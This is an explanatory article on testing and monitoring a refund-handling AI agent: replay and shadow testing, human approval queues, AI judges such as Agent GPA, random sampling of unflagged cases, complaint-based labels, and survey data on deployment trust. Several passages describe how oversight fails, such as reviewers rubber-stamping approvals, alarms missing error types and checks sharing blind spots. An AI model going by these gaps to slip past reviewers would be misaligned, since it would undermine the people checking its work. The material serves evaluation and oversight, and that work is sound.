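Before release, the shop can test the agent by replaying old requests. It loads the records as they stood on the day of the request, gives the agent the customer's first message and compares the agent's decision with what the employee did. The records must not include anything added later, or the agent may see that the shop has already paid.

A recorded conversation stops being useful once the agent asks something the employee didn't ask, because the customer's next recorded message answers a different question. Either the replay ends or a simulated customer takes over. Replay therefore works best for decisions that depend mainly on records, such as counting the days since delivery.

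In shadow running, the agent decides how to handle live customer requests but doesn't carry out its decisions. An employee talks to the customer and decides what to do, while the agent reads the same conversation and looks up the same records. If the agent calls a refund tool, for example, the software logs the call instead of issuing the refund. The employee shouldn't see the agent's choice before deciding, because comparing the two decisions is useful only if they are independent.

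Shadow running uses fresh requests and the shop's real data, but it makes the agent's work easier. The employee has already asked for the postcode, so the test can't show whether the agent would have asked. It also can't show how customers would respond to the agent's explanations. And because the refund never happens, the shop has to make up the tool's reply, so it learns nothing about how the agent handles a slow payment system.

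Suppose staff and the agent each decide the same 1,000 requests and disagree on 60. A senior colleague reviews those 60 and finds that the agent was wrong in 25 and the staff in 35. The agent's accuracy is 97.5% only if all 940 shared decisions were right. Some of them were wrong if the staff and the agent made the same mistake, such as counting a deadline from the order date when they shouldn't have. The reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of the 940.

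Some companies never let an agent change live systems. One agent in Pan and colleagues' interviews, for example, only investigates faults in computer systems and writes reports for engineers. Other teams let agents make changes in an isolated copy of the system, and programs check the result before it reaches the live system.

### Release with human approval

The agent now talks to customers, but an employee must approve each refund before it is paid. The shop might start with a small share of requests and low refund amounts. Pan and colleagues describe engineers who likewise review an agent's recommendations before acting on them. Teams also told the researchers that they release agents to their own employees first, because mistakes do less harm there and experts are available.

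In the survey, 74% of respondents used human checking, 52% used AI judges and 42% used programmed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, and the human checkers included the agent's own users as well as experts. Only 31 people answered this question, so the 95% interval for the 74% figure is wide, from about 57% to 86%. In answers to another question, 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

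Human approval catches mistakes only if the reviewer pays attention. In *Checking, checking*, Sandle (2026) uses survey findings to warn organisations not to treat human oversight as a guaranteed safeguard. An employee who has approved 200 correct refunds in a row may barely read the next one. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, "delivered 6 March, day 29", the employee can't tell that the agent opened the wrong order.

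The shop can measure how often employees miss errors by adding deliberately wrong proposals to the queue, while making sure that none of them can lead to a payment. If employees approve 10 of 40 such proposals, they miss about 25% of errors. If 5% of the agent's real proposals are wrong, then about 1.25% of all its proposals will be wrong and still be approved. The approval rate is much less informative, because employees could approve 98% of proposals either because the agent is excellent or because they aren't reading them.

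The queue also misses wrongful refusals, because the employee sees only the refunds that the agent wants to pay. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer on day 29, the employee has nothing to review. The shop needs to send some refusals for review as well, or it will learn only about refunds that the agent was wrong to propose.

### When no answer key exists

According to Anthropic's guide, monitoring an agent after release shows how it actually performs but doesn't provide ground truth for grading it. Once the agent works alone, the shop can see exactly what it did with real customers, but nobody has written down the correct response to each request.

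Some agents' mistakes take a long time to discover. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that helps medical staff get approval from insurers. Its developers learn about mistakes only through consequences such as lost money or delays for patients. When an agent writes code, by contrast, programmers can run and test it within minutes.

The lack of an answer key is a smaller problem when a program can compute some of the answers. Every night, the shop can compare what the agent told customers with what the order system contains and what the payment company paid. This catches a refund that the agent announced but never ordered, a payment of $102 instead of $120, and a second payment on the same order. Vudathala (2026), in *Agentic AI Reliability*, also bases a testing method on checking business outcomes against authoritative records.

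A program can also count the days since delivery for every refund the agent pays or refuses. It will miss decisions based on a wrong delivery date, because it reads the same record as the agent. It also can't judge whether the identity check was done properly or whether the agent's explanation misled the customer.

The shop can also apply Im's suggested rule, which specifies the types of request that may lead the agent to change data. The software can then block any refund when a customer has only asked where a parcel is.

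The Information's *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents*, which covers Salesforce and Scale AI, reports that businesses are getting better at evaluating agents as they give them longer and more important tasks. Developers call the conventional programs that grade agents programmatic verifiers. These programs are appealing after release because they can check every episode very cheaply.

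### Agent GPA

AI judges can check some things that programs can't. Snowflake, a data company, built a set of them called Agent GPA, short for goal, plan and action. As described in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), each judge assesses one aspect of the run, such as whether the plan was sound, whether the agent followed it, whether it called tools properly or whether each step fit what came before. The judges don't need an answer key, so a company can use them on live conversations.

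The researchers tested the judges on 59 runs of an agent that answers questions by searching the web. People had already marked 281 errors in these runs.

| | Agent GPA | Earlier single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 267 (95%) | 154 (55%) |
| Errors located at the right step | 241 (86%) | 138 (49%) |
| Serious errors caught | 129 of 129 | 102 of 129 |
| Minor errors caught | 46 of 57 | 13 of 57 |

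On runs of Snowflake's own data agent, the judges' scores matched people's 82% of the time on a three-point scale.

Snowflake's *What's Your Agent's GPA?* describes the result as near-human error detection. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the 95% doesn't establish it, because a judge that flagged every step would have caught all 281 errors. The paper also gives a precision for each judge, as low as 0.37 for the one that assesses plans. But precision is calculated only over the 281 known errors, so it falls when a judge flags an error that people had put in a different category. Flagging a correct step doesn't lower it. A shop that wants to know how many correct refunds the judges would flag has to run them on correct refunds.

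The judges' instructions also described how the agent worked and included one or two labelled examples from other runs of the same agent. A new user would have to supply both. Some errors would be hard for the judges to catch. If the refund agent plans to count 30 days from the order date and does so, it has followed its plan and its steps are consistent, so only a judge with access to the refund policy could detect the mistake.

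Anthropic advises developers to let such judges answer "Unknown" when they lack evidence. After release, the shop can give the conversations marked "Unknown" to a person.

### Why flagged cases are not enough

The natural way to use a judge or an alarm is to have people read whatever it flags. Pan and colleagues found that every team they interviewed about AI judges also used human review. In the arrangement they describe, the judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts read the responses with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores.

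The shop needs the random sample to estimate how often the agent is wrong, though the sample is easy to cut when reviewers are busy. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests in a month and the alarm flags 500, of which reviewers find that 150 were decided wrongly. If 2% of the other 9,500 decisions are also wrong, the alarm has missed 190 errors, more than half of the total. If errors of a kind the alarm can't detect then become more common, reviewers who read only the flagged cases will still find 150.

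If the reviewers also read 400 randomly chosen unflagged episodes and find eight errors, the estimated error rate among unflagged episodes is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 4%. The estimated total for the month is then about 250 to 520 errors. At 11 minutes per episode, the pace of Vaghasiya and colleagues' annotators, the extra reading takes about 73 hours. A shop that doesn't have that much time could read fewer episodes and accept a wider range.

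Since a wrong payment costs the shop much more than a wrong refusal, it may want to sample a larger share of payments than of refusals. It then has to weight each sampled episode by the number of episodes it represents, or the payments will count for too much in the overall error rate.

### Complaints and reversals

Companies get some labels for free from what happens after a decision. If the agent refuses a refund that is due, the customer may complain and an employee may reverse the decision. The bank may reclaim a payment, or the returned box may turn out to be empty. These events can reveal facts that a reviewer could not have learned from the conversation.

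But a customer who receives $120 by mistake is unlikely to complain, so a shop that judges its agent by complaints will see wrong refusals and miss wrong payments. If it then adjusts the agent to reduce complaints, the agent will probably make too many wrong payments.

Customers don't complain about every wrong refusal. Anthropic notes that user feedback is sparse, comes from those who choose to give it and leans towards severe problems. A convincing explanation makes a complaint even less likely. When the agent tells a customer that the 30 days run from the order date, the customer may well believe it and not complain. An agent that gives no reason might get more complaints even if it is wrong just as often.

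The labels also arrive late. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 100 customers in March, and 12 of them complain that month and another 18 in April. At the end of March, the shop's chart shows only 12 of the 30 complaints. If the same thing happens every month and the shop groups complaints by the date of the decision, the latest month will always look better than the earlier ones. A fair comparison allows the same time for complaints about every decision, for example by counting only those made within 60 days.

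An agent's decision may have been correct even if an employee later reverses it. For example, an employee may refund a customer on day 31 as a gesture of goodwill, although the agent was right to refuse under a 30-day limit. The shop needs to record why the employee changed the decision. Otherwise, it will label the refusal as a mistake and train the agent to break the rule.

### Turning incidents into tests

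A confirmed mistake is worth turning into a regression test. For example, if a shop's agent wrongly refused a refund because it used an old email instead of the carrier's log, the shop saves the records as they stood before the decision, writes an answer key and adds the case to its regression set. The old version of the agent should fail the new test and the repaired version should pass. If the old version passes, either the mistake happens only in some runs or the test is missing whatever caused it.

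If the shop tests only one case, its developers may fix the problem too narrowly, for example by telling the agent to ignore emails. The shop should therefore add a few variations of the original case, including one in which the email is newer than the log and correct. It should also save the records immediately, because Datadog had to discard many of its labels after the data behind them expired.

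Maintaining these tests takes ongoing work. According to *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), this includes defining tasks that reflect expert knowledge, scoring them reliably, and checking that the results support the claims based on them. At Anthropic, a dedicated team maintains the shared software, while product teams and experts in each field write most of the tasks.

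Anthropic compares all these checks to slices of Swiss cheese, where an error that slips through a hole in one slice may be caught by the next. If their misses are independent, three checks that each miss 20% of errors would together miss only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But checks can miss the same errors, for example if the person who wrote the tests, the employee who approves refunds and the AI judge all rely on the same mistaken training manual.

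### What surveys show

Companies find that agents can still fail after passing tests. Salesforce, which sells agents, describes agents that "pass every test case and still fail the customer". The technology news site VentureBeat asked companies about such failures in three waves of a survey in the summer of 2026. It also asked whether they allow changes to live systems, such as releasing a new version, based on automated evaluation alone, or plan to within a year. That question was not about individual actions such as refunds.

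| Wave | Respondents | Allow or plan changes without human review (%) | Saw an agent or AI feature pass internal tests, then fail customers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | 66 | 50 |
| July | 108 | 75 | 49 |
| August | 140 | 56 | 61 |

The June figures come from VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026). The July sample size and failure rate come from *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a summary of VentureBeat's research by the consultancy Renascence. The August results and the 75% for July come from Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026). The columns aren't perfectly comparable because the 75% and 56% leave out companies without autonomous agents, while the June figure may include them. August's 61% also covers only companies that test before release.

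The fall from 75% to 56% in a month is too large to dismiss as ordinary sampling error. In August, 84% of respondents' companies used autonomous agents. If the share was the same in July, the comparison covers about 91 people in July and 118 in August, and the 95% interval for the fall is roughly 6 to 32 points.

That calculation assumes random samples, but the July and August respondents were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group. This difference doesn't explain the fall, because the share also dropped from 88% to 61% among those decision-makers. But reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies seldom adopt software that quickly, so the groups probably differed in other ways. The June figure was 66%, so the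 series rises and then falls, and showing a trend would take several more waves.

The finding that failures occur after testing is better supported, since in every wave about half the respondents or more reported one. The surveys don't show how serious these failures were or how many releases went well, but they suggest why some companies are cautious. In June, only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation, although only about a quarter ran real-time quality checks on live traffic. An older survey of 603 business and technology leaders, from July 2025, found that 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core processes on their own, while 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. Fortune (2025) reports that Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software, sponsored the survey.

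### Official requirements

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it, document the limits of that evidence, and monitor the system in production. The framework doesn't set a pass rate or prescribe how to judge an agent's decisions.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its accuracy duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk, for example in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Providers of these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state in the instructions for use what that level is and how they measured it, and collect data on performance after release. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so providers have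 to check which date applies to their system. An ordinary refund agent isn't on the high-risk list, so the shop can decide how accurate it has to be.
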